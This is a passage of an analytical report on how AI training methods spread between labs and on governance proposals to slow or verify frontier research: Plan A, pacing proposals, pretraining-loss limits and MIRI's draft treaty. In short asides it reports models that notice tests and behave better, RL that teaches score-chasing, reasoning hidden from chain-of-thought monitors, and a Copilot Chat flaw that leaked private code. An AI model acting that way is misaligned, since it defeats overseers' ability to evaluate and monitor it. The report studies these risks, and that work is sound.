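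Compute mattered more for the best models. It accounted for 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the top model in the first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the top model in the last period. The table shows what changed between these two models, and between two small models that each scored just over 15%. The figures are changes in log-odds and do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Source of change | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
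|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

GPT-4.5 took an estimated 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which alone would account for more than the whole improvement. Among the small models, better methods made up for a 50-fold cut in compute, and half of their contribution was private to the developer. The 50-fold figure overstates the cut, because Nvidia made Minitron by shrinking and distilling a larger model, and the figure leaves out the compute used to train that model.

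### How far to trust the 80–90% figure

The figure describes growth over time, so a competitor cannot use it to compare two labs at the same point in time. If two labs have equal compute, any difference between them must come from data, methods or luck, however much compute has grown since 2023. Mertens and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's private advantage over small developers was equivalent to having about 10 times as much compute, and Anthropic's to about 9 times. But neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from no advantage, nor is the estimate for xAI. The study therefore provides little information about private methods at the leading closed labs.

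The compute figures are also doubtful, because those for large closed models are estimates from a single website, LifeArchitect.ai. If its figure for GPT-4.5 is ten times too high, compute's contribution in the table falls from 2.9 to 2.1.

The estimates for mixture-of-experts models have a more serious problem. Mertens and colleagues apply the six-FLOP rule to all of a model's weights, which puts DeepSeek-V3 at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Each token uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights, so the true figure is about 3 × 10²⁴. The mistake makes the model look 18 times less efficient than it was, and may explain why DeepSeek has the smallest private advantage of the ten major developers, a factor of 2.3.

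This error weakens the study's main check on its result. When the researchers left out the closed models with estimated compute, DeepSeek-V3 became the top model, and they attributed 1.5 of its log-odds gain over Llama 2 to compute. With the corrected figure and the same slope, compute accounts for only about 0.5 of the total gain of 1.8. This calculation is rough because a full correction would also change the slope, but compute no longer clearly accounts for most of the gain.

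Two other choices limit what the study can show about private methods. It excludes reasoning models such as o1, the best-known recent case of a secret training method. It also counts FLOP rather than chips or money, so it misses the engineering that makes chips run faster. The developer term, however, is too broad to measure skill alone, because it includes good data and access to a strong model for distillation.

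More compute clearly drove much of the improvement in the best models, but 80–90% is too precise for this evidence. The finding that methods matter a lot for smaller models is better supported, since it appears in several parts of the analysis.

Small models can also seem to catch up because of how researchers measure them. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026) shows that if scores on a test can't exceed 100%, the gap between large and small models must eventually close, as long as the small ones keep improving towards the same limit. On other measures, the gap may not close. The paper estimates that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. Scores of 98% and 99% look almost equal, but the model that scores 99% makes half as many mistakes, which matters if someone wants it to work alone for hours.

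### Is inside knowledge worth two and a half months?

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI*, Buck of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that the private information that comes with a job at a leading AI company is about as useful as knowing now what Buck would otherwise know in 2.5 months. Company staff whom Buck asked gave a similar median answer.

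The estimate is low partly because employees learn mainly their own company's secrets, and partly because Buck thinks there are few important secrets. One was the Chinchilla balance between model size and data, which people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew before DeepMind published it. Another was o1, which OpenAI kept secret for about ten months. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about o1's training method.

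Inside knowledge is probably worth more than this to someone trying to build a competing model. Buck asked what would help make AI go well, and so gave most weight to how companies train models to behave safely and least to algorithms. A competitor would probably reverse that order. Buck also talks to company researchers all the time and hears industry rumours, so most outsiders know less than Buck does.

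Knowing a result is also different from being able to reproduce it. The crystal ball would reveal facts, but an employee can run experiments and ask colleagues why an earlier one failed. In Collins's study, visitors had much the same advantage over readers.

Buck argues that companies have few secrets, citing as evidence that open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. But the developers of open-weight models probably used a lot of distillation, as Buck acknowledges, and this can hide a larger gap in methods.

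The value of 2.5 months also depends on the pace of research. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guessed in February, 2.5 months of progress is equivalent to having 1.6 times as much compute. At 50-fold a year, the top of Epoch's range, the factor is 2.3. Buck expects the insiders' advantage to shrink in the near term, as competition forces companies to release models sooner. It could then grow a lot if one company pulls ahead by using AI for its own research and no longer needs to release its best models.

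### Forty-four ways to leak

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes by which an insight could leak, 38 of them from an earlier RAND study of how thieves might steal model weights. The six new ones include former employees, people looking over a researcher's shoulder, and elicitation, in which a spy gets secrets out of someone through friendly conversation. These routes matter more for insights than for weights because a short conversation is enough to reveal an idea but not to transfer a huge weights file.

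The experts RAND consulted worried most about human sources. They also judged that some routes, including former employees and exposed passwords, were open even to an amateur with a few days and $1,000. RAND's five security levels match defences to increasingly capable attackers:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Attackers' resources | Examples of added defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Software that detects intruders |
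| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Sharing research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Formal compartments; monitoring of staff behaviour |
| 4 | Leading state hackers | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Disconnected networks; strict rules on foreign travel |
| 5 | Top-priority state operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | No remote work; living quarters on site |

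The resources in the third row describe outside groups. An insider may have far less money but already has access.

Level 2 is mostly good practice and costs little. At Level 5, researchers could discuss protected insights only in approved secure places, and nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The lab would need shielded buildings, separate suppliers for different compartments and staff vetting close to government standards. Some of this would take years to set up and might require government help. RAND says only that such a system could plausibly stop most top-priority attacks by the most capable states.

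The largest drawback may be slower research. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas, and strict compartments prevent this. One team could struggle with a problem that another has already solved, as happened between the British laser laboratories. RAND's experts largely agreed that the strongest measures were both necessary against such attackers and very costly, but disagreed about whether the insights justified them.

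### Can AI researchers replace human skill?

Equipment can come to do what once took a skilled person. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but laboratories now buy a machine. Adding Muon to PyTorch was a similar step.

AI could do the same for research skill in general. A weapons designer took ten years to train and could work in only one place. An AI that does research is a file, so its owner can run as many copies as they have chips for, each with everything the original has learned. The Shenzhen engineers' AuraKernel agent already records what works, which human engineers often don't find time to do.

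Current AI can replace some skills better than others. Agents in the contest that produced Muon were better at tuning methods than at inventing them, though stronger models have since appeared. AI may take longest to replace human judgement about the largest training runs, because no lab can let an AI practise on thousands of runs that each take months, as it can with small runs.

The effect on how methods spread depends on who can use the AI. If a company sells access to its best AI for research, a lab with few experts can rent the skill it lacks, and hiring from competitors matters less. If the company keeps the model for itself, its advantage in skill could grow quickly and no longer depend on keeping its employees. A follower could still use a weaker AI to rediscover the same methods by trial and error, but it would need compute for the failed experiments.

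AI systems that can do research would also change what a thief can gain. RAND distinguishes stealing weights, which gives a thief one finished model, from stealing insights, which helps the thief build many. Stealing the weights of a system that is good at AI research would do both. But those weights might be easier to protect than human know-how, because a lab can keep a large file on a few guarded servers.

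The lab's own staff would still have to use the system, which creates another way for information to leak. A coding assistant with access to all of a company's code can show employees parts they aren't allowed to see. Outsiders may also be able to exploit such tools. In 2025 security researchers showed that a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat let attackers extract code from private repositories. To prevent such leaks, RAND's fourth level bans coding assistants that run on outside computers, so a lab at that level would have to run its own.

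## Slowing research under full transparency: Plan A and measured speed limits

*AI 2040: Plan A* proposes to slow AI research while publishing almost all of it. It describes, year by year, how the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, from 2030 to 2040. In its announcement, the AI Futures Project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. The team, led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the odds of anything like it happening at 5–20% (Rodriguez and Cox 2026, summarising a late July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo). Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe.

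### Who agrees to what

The US and China make the deal first, and other countries with large AI programs or a part in making chips join later. Each government regulates its own companies and can check on the other governments. They take joint control of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move both into data centers that the other side's inspectors can visit. The plan's team estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text.

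Both countries then accept a ceiling on what their AIs can do, and they raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts and put huge numbers of these AIs to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably do what people intend. China has a reason to accept because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. The American side is less realistic, and Alexander openly says that the plan assumes the US makes good decisions.

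Kokotajlo reduces the plan to four principles: buy time, publish the research, spread AI widely and keep the progress reversible. To keep it reversible, if the deal broke down, the governments would destroy the data centers built since it began. A renewed race would then start with roughly as much computing power as before the deal.

### What gets out and what stays in

Under what the plan calls total research transparency, the public can see algorithms, code, documentation and experiments. Model weights, some datasets and some training settings stay inside the research data centers, but anyone can rent computing power there and get the same access as a company's own researchers. Ordinary customers' conversations with AI can stay private.

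The data centers send out only about one megabyte per second in total. Users bid for a share of this connection, and a public database keeps a copy of everything that leaves. The cap affects the kinds of method very differently. A training program of 50,000 lines is about two megabytes and gets out in two seconds. The 29 terabytes of coding tasks in SWE-rebench V2 would take 11 months, even with the whole connection to themselves. (Much of that is ordinary software that a recipient could reinstall, so the real delay would be shorter.)

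Under the cap, a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, could be stolen over the network in under 12 days, not the decades that Alexander suggests. A theft would take twenty years only if the weights took up about 630 terabytes. Models of today's size are better protected by the fact that everyone can inspect the traffic, so a thief would have to hide the weights in it.

Plan A recommends publication even though it helps covert projects, because it treats bad regulation as the greater risk. Officials would have to decide which methods are too dangerous to allow, and if research stayed secret, the only experts with up-to-date knowledge would work for the companies being regulated. Publication also lets rivals and academics challenge a company's safety claims, and makes it harder to train a hidden loyalty into a model.

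Full transparency should also weaken the race for better methods. The team's example is "neuralese", in which a model would reason in internal numbers that people can't read. Many researchers would rather keep reasoning readable, but each company has a reason to explore neuralese in case a competitor does. If every discovery became public immediately, a company that developed neuralese would make its models harder to monitor without gaining a lasting advantage.

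That argument is sound but incomplete. A company would still have some incentive to make discoveries, because it could profit from being the first to use them. AI researchers have also often given away their best ideas, including the transformer, so removing the profit from secrecy won't stop those who would have shared their work anyway.

### Sharing as a bargain

The idea of sharing technology to make a race less dangerous is older than Plan A. In Stafford and Trager's 2022 model of dangerous technology races, the leader shares its discoveries in return for the laggard's restraint. A laggard that already has the technology has less reason to cut corners on safety to catch up. Similarly, under international nuclear agreements, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept inspections in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power.

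Plan A is a looser bargain because published methods reach everyone, including governments that have promised nothing. If China cheated, the US could not withhold the next discovery from it without ending publication for everyone, but it could withhold chips or threaten the new data centers. Plan A therefore relies on control of computing hardware to keep the parties to their promises.

Methods that spread easily would be of little use in bargaining, because a laggard that expects to catch up within months will not give up much for early access. DeepSeek, for example, matched o1 four months after OpenAI announced it, without any agreement.

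### Steering progress towards computing

In the story, the governments steer companies so that most of the improvement in their models comes from more training compute, not from better methods. The argument has four steps:

1. A method is information. Once a lab publishes it, a covert project can use it too.
2. Chips are physical objects, so a new licensed data center adds nothing to a covert project's supply.
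3. Progress from computing therefore leaves the covert project further behind, while progress from methods helps it along.
4. Governments can limit progress from computing by counting chips, and can reverse some of it by destroying data centers. Nobody can take back a published method.

A note to this argument distinguishes algorithmic progress that is easy to communicate, such as new architectures and better optimisation algorithms, from progress that cannot easily diffuse, such as huge libraries of RL environments, hardware-software codesign, and algorithms that depend on scale or computing. It does not mention tacit knowledge. The note recommends that the rules agreed by the US and China steer companies towards the second kind "when possible".

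So the note doesn't call for a ban on new architectures or optimisers, though another part of the plan lets the two governments discuss a particular line of research and agree to ban it.

The team also guesses, very roughly, that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency. The guess falls to 47% under "filtered transparency", where researchers work behind a security boundary and auditors publish redacted reports, and to 14% if researchers could not leave the site or send any information out. The table shows what these guesses would mean after five years, assuming each percentage applies to the logarithm of the efficiency gain.

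| Regime | Share that leaks | Leaked gain if methods improve 3-fold a year | Leaked gain if methods improve 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total transparency | 67% | 40-fold | 3.9-fold |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 13-fold | 2.6-fold |
| No information leaves | 14% | 2.2-fold | 1.3-fold |

Slow research that is fully published leaks less than fast research behind a security boundary. This supports the team's choice to rely mainly on discovering fewer new methods, since the team considers the strictest secrecy incredibly difficult to achieve.

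The 67% may be too high. The right figure depends on how much progress comes from ideas and how much from large datasets. Patel and Han found in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) that better model recipes supplied only about a third of the efficiency gain from 2019 to 2025, measured on a logarithmic scale, and better data supplied the rest. If all the recipes leaked and none of the data did, the 40-fold figure in the table would fall to about 7-fold. But Patel and Han used small models and public text collections, and a good way of filtering text is also an idea that a lab could publish.

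### Are methods that spread slowly safer to permit?

The case is strongest for scale-dependent methods. If a method's gain grew with computing power as steeply as the transformer's appears to, a project with 200 times less computing power would get about 7.5 times less benefit from it. The evidence for that slope comes from small models, but the gain probably does grow with scale. Destroying the new data centers would also remove much of the benefit, because the method would help less in the smaller runs that were still possible.

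Hardware-software codesign offers less protection than the note implies. DeepSeek struggled to move its training to Huawei's chips, so chip-specific methods can hold back a lab with different hardware. But a covert project would probably use chips diverted before inspectors counted them, and licensed data centers would have many chips of the same kind. Under full transparency, the project could download code written for exactly those chips. Codesign would become a barrier only as the licensed data centers replaced their chips with newer ones.

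Libraries of RL environments would not spread at first, because they are large and the rule on datasets keeps some of them private. How long this lasts depends on how expensive the libraries are to rebuild. AI pipelines can already produce coding environments for about $12 each, but expert-made tasks in other fields would take longer to rebuild.

Distillation is a problem for the whole argument, including the second step. A new data center gives a covert project no chips, but if the public can use the model trained there, the project can train its own model on the answers. Plan A can't easily prevent this because one of its aims is broad access to the best models. It does allow fully private use only for models behind the frontier, so use of frontier models would leave records that investigators could check for large-scale distillation.

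I also question how reversible the growth in computing is. In the story, Americans come to live on a dividend pegged to computing, and by 2035 it pays each person $1.6 million a year. To reverse that growth, a president would have to destroy much of the source of that income during a crisis with China. The threat might still deter cheating, but each year of growth would make it harder to carry out.

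### Would a covert project fall behind?

The team assumes a covert project with computing power equal to about 500,000 H100 chips. In the story, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029. Roughly half are used for AI research, which gives the open labs about 200 times the covert project's computing power. According to Alexander, the team estimates that the covert project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build better AIs.

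One commenter found this baffling because the open labs in the story are only about a year from superintelligence when they slow down. The team replied that computing power drives progress and the covert project has very little of it.

By a rough calculation, the covert project would have to improve its methods 1.7-fold a year to make up a 200-fold shortfall in ten years. At the threefold annual rate that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023, closing the gap would take under five years. At tenfold a year, Epoch AI's guess from February, it would take a little over two. With leaks of 67%, open research advancing threefold a year would give the project a 40-fold gain in five years, and it would have to find only the other fivefold itself. If open research advanced 1.5-fold a year, ten years of leaks would give the project about a 15-fold gain.

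The decade is therefore believable only if the governments slow the discovery of new methods. The calculation may be too pessimistic, because the covert project would also lack computing power for experiments and would gain less from scale-dependent methods. But the project could be dangerous without matching the open labs, because it only has to reach the level that they have agreed not to cross.

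### The worry about small labs

Some critics think Plan A targets the wrong people, because its rules mostly cover what companies do with giant clusters and leave researchers free to exchange ideas. One critic expects these researchers to find and publish a learning algorithm so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman AI. Steven Byrnes has similarly argued that researchers with toy models are the bottleneck, and that once they publish the right approach, tens of thousands of groups could train such a system. The first critic would penalise researchers for passing on new knowledge, with the aim of slowing the field drastically.

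Defenders reply that Plan A does restrict algorithmic research and weakens the motive for it. They also argue that about 90% of past algorithmic progress depended on scale, so a small lab is unlikely to make much progress alone. This history is reassuring about improvements to the transformer, but it is little evidence about an approach that replaces it. Alexander partly concedes the point, since he expects that an AI that needs a city-sized data center today will eventually need only academic hardware. He gives this as a reason to finish within a few decades.

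The restrictions would also be hard to apply. Another critic imagines an Indian company that publishes a dataset for making its AI more pleasant to use. Academics sense that the model has become smarter, but no standard benchmark shows it, and the paper is too vague to reproduce. Regulators would have to decide whether this was a forbidden advance. A different proposal avoids such judgements by heavily restricting the supply of chips and letting research continue, which reverses Plan A's priorities. Its proponent thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The proposal would also leave researchers free to look for the efficient algorithm that worries Byrnes.

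### The pacing proposals of autumn 2026

AI companies themselves began proposing slower development, though on a much smaller scale than Plan A. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he called for common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

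A second essay followed on November 30. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days.

These waits would slow easily shared and hard-to-share methods alike, because they restrict the AI that does the research. Restricting that AI makes sense if it accounts for 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration. *KI macht sich selber besser* (stol.it) reports that it may, though METR calls the figure uncertain. But the waits are short. If methods improve tenfold a year, a lab that stopped all research for 14 days would lose a gain of about 9%, and one that stopped for 60 to 90 days would lose a factor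 of 1.5 to 1.8. The actual losses would be smaller, since people and older models would keep working.

The blog post's main objection is that outsiders cannot check any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and the company decides which work counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day rule. Plan A's research logs would solve that problem, but they would also make the methods public.

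The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants to extend the US lead so that the country has more time and leverage to manage the risks of automated AI research. It recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, help for companies against distillation, and monitoring of computing by intelligence agencies. Plan A, by contrast, would give the lead away to remove the pressure to race. Both proposals focus on controlling computing, and would have trouble with a method that a rival could learn from a conversation.

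### Pretraining loss as a measure of pace

Pachocki's November essay for OpenAI proposed that developers agree not to train past a limit, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete safety milestone. They would then set the next limit. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Pachocki named no first limit or date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out, but expected new transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70.

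A measured speed limit is attractive because an inspector doesn't need to know how a lab improved its model. A better architecture, a new optimiser, cleaner text or more chips can all lower the loss, and the measurement includes the gain whether the method is secret or public. A limit on FLOP would miss any improvement in efficiency. This gap already matters because, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less.

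When a limit would start to bind depends on whether the recent pace continues. At the pace that Cotra and Denain measured for the period since February 2026, OpenAI would go from 0.76, the level of the model behind its mathematical breakthroughs, to the 0.68–0.70 window in about five to six months. At the earlier pace, it would take roughly three years.

The jump may have a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. When it fixed this around March 2026, it benefited all at once from two years of research and from chips it had not been able to use well. This fits the dates, and gw is right that METR's analysis should have considered it, though gw doesn't claim to have proved it.

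Labs are also hard to compare because they divide text into different tokens and test on different data. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's dataset, with the same tokens. In a statement quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, it reported a score of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. But a lab that has the test text can train on similar text and lower its score without making a better model. An inspector could keep the text private and run the test, but would need access to every lab's base model.

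### What the measure misses

Loss describes the model before reinforcement learning, so nothing a lab gains from RL appears in it. Pachocki lists this weakness. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer showed how large it is. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and compared loss with scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. IT之家 gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

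| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

A limit on loss would also encourage labs to rely more on RL, and Kaplan warns that badly designed environments can teach a model to chase its score or pursue the wrong goals. Plan A's note would similarly steer companies towards large libraries of RL environments, because these spread slowly. Such libraries are hard for a covert project to copy, but training on them can still be risky.

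Larger pretrained models may be easier to align. Anthropic's automated misalignment score falls from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Kaplan also accepts OpenAI's main concern, that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

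Kaplan would combine several measures: benchmarks run after all training is finished, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, records of how much AI speeds up research, resident outside auditors, and a delay before a lab uses a new model to build the next one. These benchmarks would measure gains from RL that loss does not reflect. But benchmarks quickly stop being informative, which is why Pachocki wanted to use loss.

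Even under a well-measured limit, labs could keep looking for better methods while they waited for it to rise. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) lists this among Anthropic's objections. If methods kept improving threefold a year during a two-year halt, labs would have a ninefold gain ready to use when the limit rose. At tenfold a year, the gain would be a hundredfold. If gw is right about OpenAI, its 2026 models are already an example of accumulated gains being released at once.

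## Banning research: compute caps and how compliance could be checked

Labs that have to wait before training a bigger model can use the time to look for better methods. A ban on research would prevent this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, published a draft treaty with such a ban in November 2025. MIRI proposes a measure this strict because, according to its *Summary* (2026), a superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe.

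### The draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the US and China, each with a veto. The restrictions could last for decades, until alignment research had a years-long record of success. The limits on training depend on the size of the run:

| Training run | Rule |
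|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, over 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the cap would ban runs of that size. For runs in the middle band, the developer would have to show inspectors all its code and training data.

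Owners would also have 120 days to move any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, into a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit by accident. The 16-chip threshold also fits the training limits. With 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, so they would reach 10²² FLOP in a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴.

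The research ban would cover methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also cover ways of training across many small sites, better manufacturing of AI chips and more efficient chip designs. Officials would classify each restricted activity as either prohibited or controlled, meaning allowed under monitoring. Nobody could fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal.

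The draft's definition of frontier methods includes architectures, optimisers, training algorithms, ways of dividing work between chips, and the selection and generation of data. It would cover almost every advance described so far, whether or not the advance spreads easily, but it would not cover prompting.

### Why limits on chips are not enough

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and give three reasons for doing it anyway.

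One problem is that training methods steadily improve. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then in a little over five years a model that takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²². Anyone could then train it without telling the inspectors. At tenfold a year, this would happen in two and a half years. The coalition could keep lowering its limits, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

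Progress can also come in jumps. One estimate is that the transformer cut the computing needed to reach the same performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. A jump like that might not give the coalition time to respond, as steady progress would.

Their third worry is an approach other than deep learning that needs far fewer chips. Limits on chips would do little to stop it.

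### How much computing it takes to invent a method

Chip limits could still slow research indirectly, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) measured how many they have needed. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, listed 36 pretraining methods used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the earlier models they were based on. The list excludes methods that the developers did not use, even highly cited ones.

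For each method, Barnett estimated the total compute used in the paper that introduced it and the speed of the hardware. Barnett calculated total compute by adding up the FLOP for every model trained in the paper, including comparison runs, and hardware speed from the number and type of chips. Some papers gave too little detail, and some authors supplied figures directly. The table shows a selection, with hardware speeds converted into H100s.

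| Method | Year | Computing for the experiments (FLOP) | Hardware (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| AdamW | 2017 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.3 |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | 2 × 10²¹ | 2 |
| An early method for 8-bit training | 2023 | 1 × 10²³ | 16 |
| ZeRO (splits the optimiser's data between chips) | 2019 | Negligible | 51 |
| PTD-P (combines three ways of dividing a model between chips) | 2021 | Negligible | 485 |
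| DeepSeek's load-balancing rule | 2024 | 3 × 10²¹ | Unknown |
| Multi-head latent attention (MLA) | 2024 | 2 × 10²³ | Unknown |

Nine of the 36 methods took almost no computing in total. Most of these change how the software carries out a calculation without changing the result, so researchers could test them in a few training steps. But they often needed many chips at once.

Barnett then found that researchers could have developed about half of the methods under a cap of eight H100s, and about half under a cap on total computing at the level used to train GPT-2. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls probably do little to slow it in rival countries.

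The result for total computing is firmer than the one for hardware, because it covers all 36 methods, while the hardware is known for only 23. Half of the 36 took less than 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s could perform in about four days at 40% utilisation. Of the 23 methods with known hardware, 13 would fit on eight H100s, but many of the methods without hardware figures used a lot of computing. At the same utilisation, eight H100s would have needed about 19 months for the MLA experiments, so a cap on chips would at least have delayed MLA.

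None of the 36 methods on Barnett's list took as much as 10²⁴ FLOP to develop, and 24 took less than 10²². This suggests that MIRI's ban on large training runs would not have stopped the experiments behind any of them. The 16-chip limit would have brought some of those experiments under monitoring, but preventing most of them would have depended on the ban on research.

That may change, because experiments are getting bigger. Excluding methods that used negligible compute, compute per method grew about 2.5-fold a year and hardware speed about 2.1-fold. If both trends continue, the typical new method in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP, and caps at that level could then slow research.

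### What Barnett's figures leave out

The published experiments exclude failed trials, which may have used far more computing than the successful ones. They also exclude much of the later testing at scale. For example, Moonshot's large test of Muon, which is not on the list, took thousands of times as much computing as a run in the contest that introduced Muon. A study of the first paper on each advance would count only the early experiments.

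Post-training is also missing. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 chips, so an eight-chip cap might have prevented that training run. Closed labs' methods are missing too, and those labs run the largest experiments.

The figures also tend to overstate how much compute researchers needed, because those with plenty of chips have little reason to economise. Under a cap, they would run smaller trials and give up on bad ideas sooner. Barnett therefore treats the figures as a minimum for the compute researchers used, but not for what they needed. They are good evidence that researchers can discover useful methods with few chips, but weaker evidence that a lab could find out which of those methods are worth using in a frontier model.

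### Who might break a ban, and how inspectors could tell

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a secret project with hidden data centers and excellent security. Established companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek are skilled, well known to inspectors, and generally law-abiding. Rogue academics and small groups have few resources, so they would probably progress slowly unless they found a completely new approach.

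Scher lists 28 possible ways of checking or supporting a ban:

| Purpose | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finding covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants |
| Monitoring declared organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, review before publication |
| Checking declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training code, monitoring what people ask AI models to do |
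| Preventing spread | 3 | Securing methods and data, blocking AI that can do research |

Scher rates whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work as the most effective ways to detect covert projects. Rewards for whistleblowers could be modeled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. A whistleblower in an AI project might also need asylum for their whole family.

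Scher prefers automated checks for declared companies. An AI would read the company's code and experiment logs and report only possible violations, so human inspectors would not see the company's trade secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure the AI saw all the code and that nobody had tricked it. A similar system would look for people using AI models to do banned research.

There are fairly few people to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences.

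Most researchers would probably stop if their work became a crime. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its former level, and calls the figure speculative. If efficiency triples every year, a 300-fold gain takes about five years. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the same gain would take about 52 years. Progress would probably slow by less than that, because the people who carried on might be unusually committed and could try the best ideas first.

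AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes a simpler system called whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies, with permission to read messages, code and records of chip use. Many companies already log their employees' screens and keystrokes, so the inspectors could use existing systems. They could also see which skills a post-training dataset was meant to improve, and could disallow particular RL environments. This looks practical for known companies, but it would not help inspectors find undeclared projects.

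### Checking monitored clusters for new methods

One of the checks that Scher rates most highly does not require inspectors to find the secret laboratory. It relies on the violator's need for more chips:

1. A covert group discovers a better method on a small hidden cluster.
2. To train a powerful model with it, the group needs a large cluster, and inspectors monitor nearly all of those.
3. Before the run, the group has to submit its training code.
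4. A reviewer, probably an AI, compares the code with methods that were public before the ban or that officials have approved.
5. An unfamiliar method that matters for frontier AI is evidence that somebody has done banned research.

The group could submit false code. Under the draft agreement, inspectors could rerun part of the declared work on other chips and compare the results.

This check makes a secret discovery much less useful. It could also catch an established company that secretly did banned research and then tried to use the result in a product. But it works only on monitored chips, so a government with a large enough hidden data center could avoid it.

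### Hidden data centers

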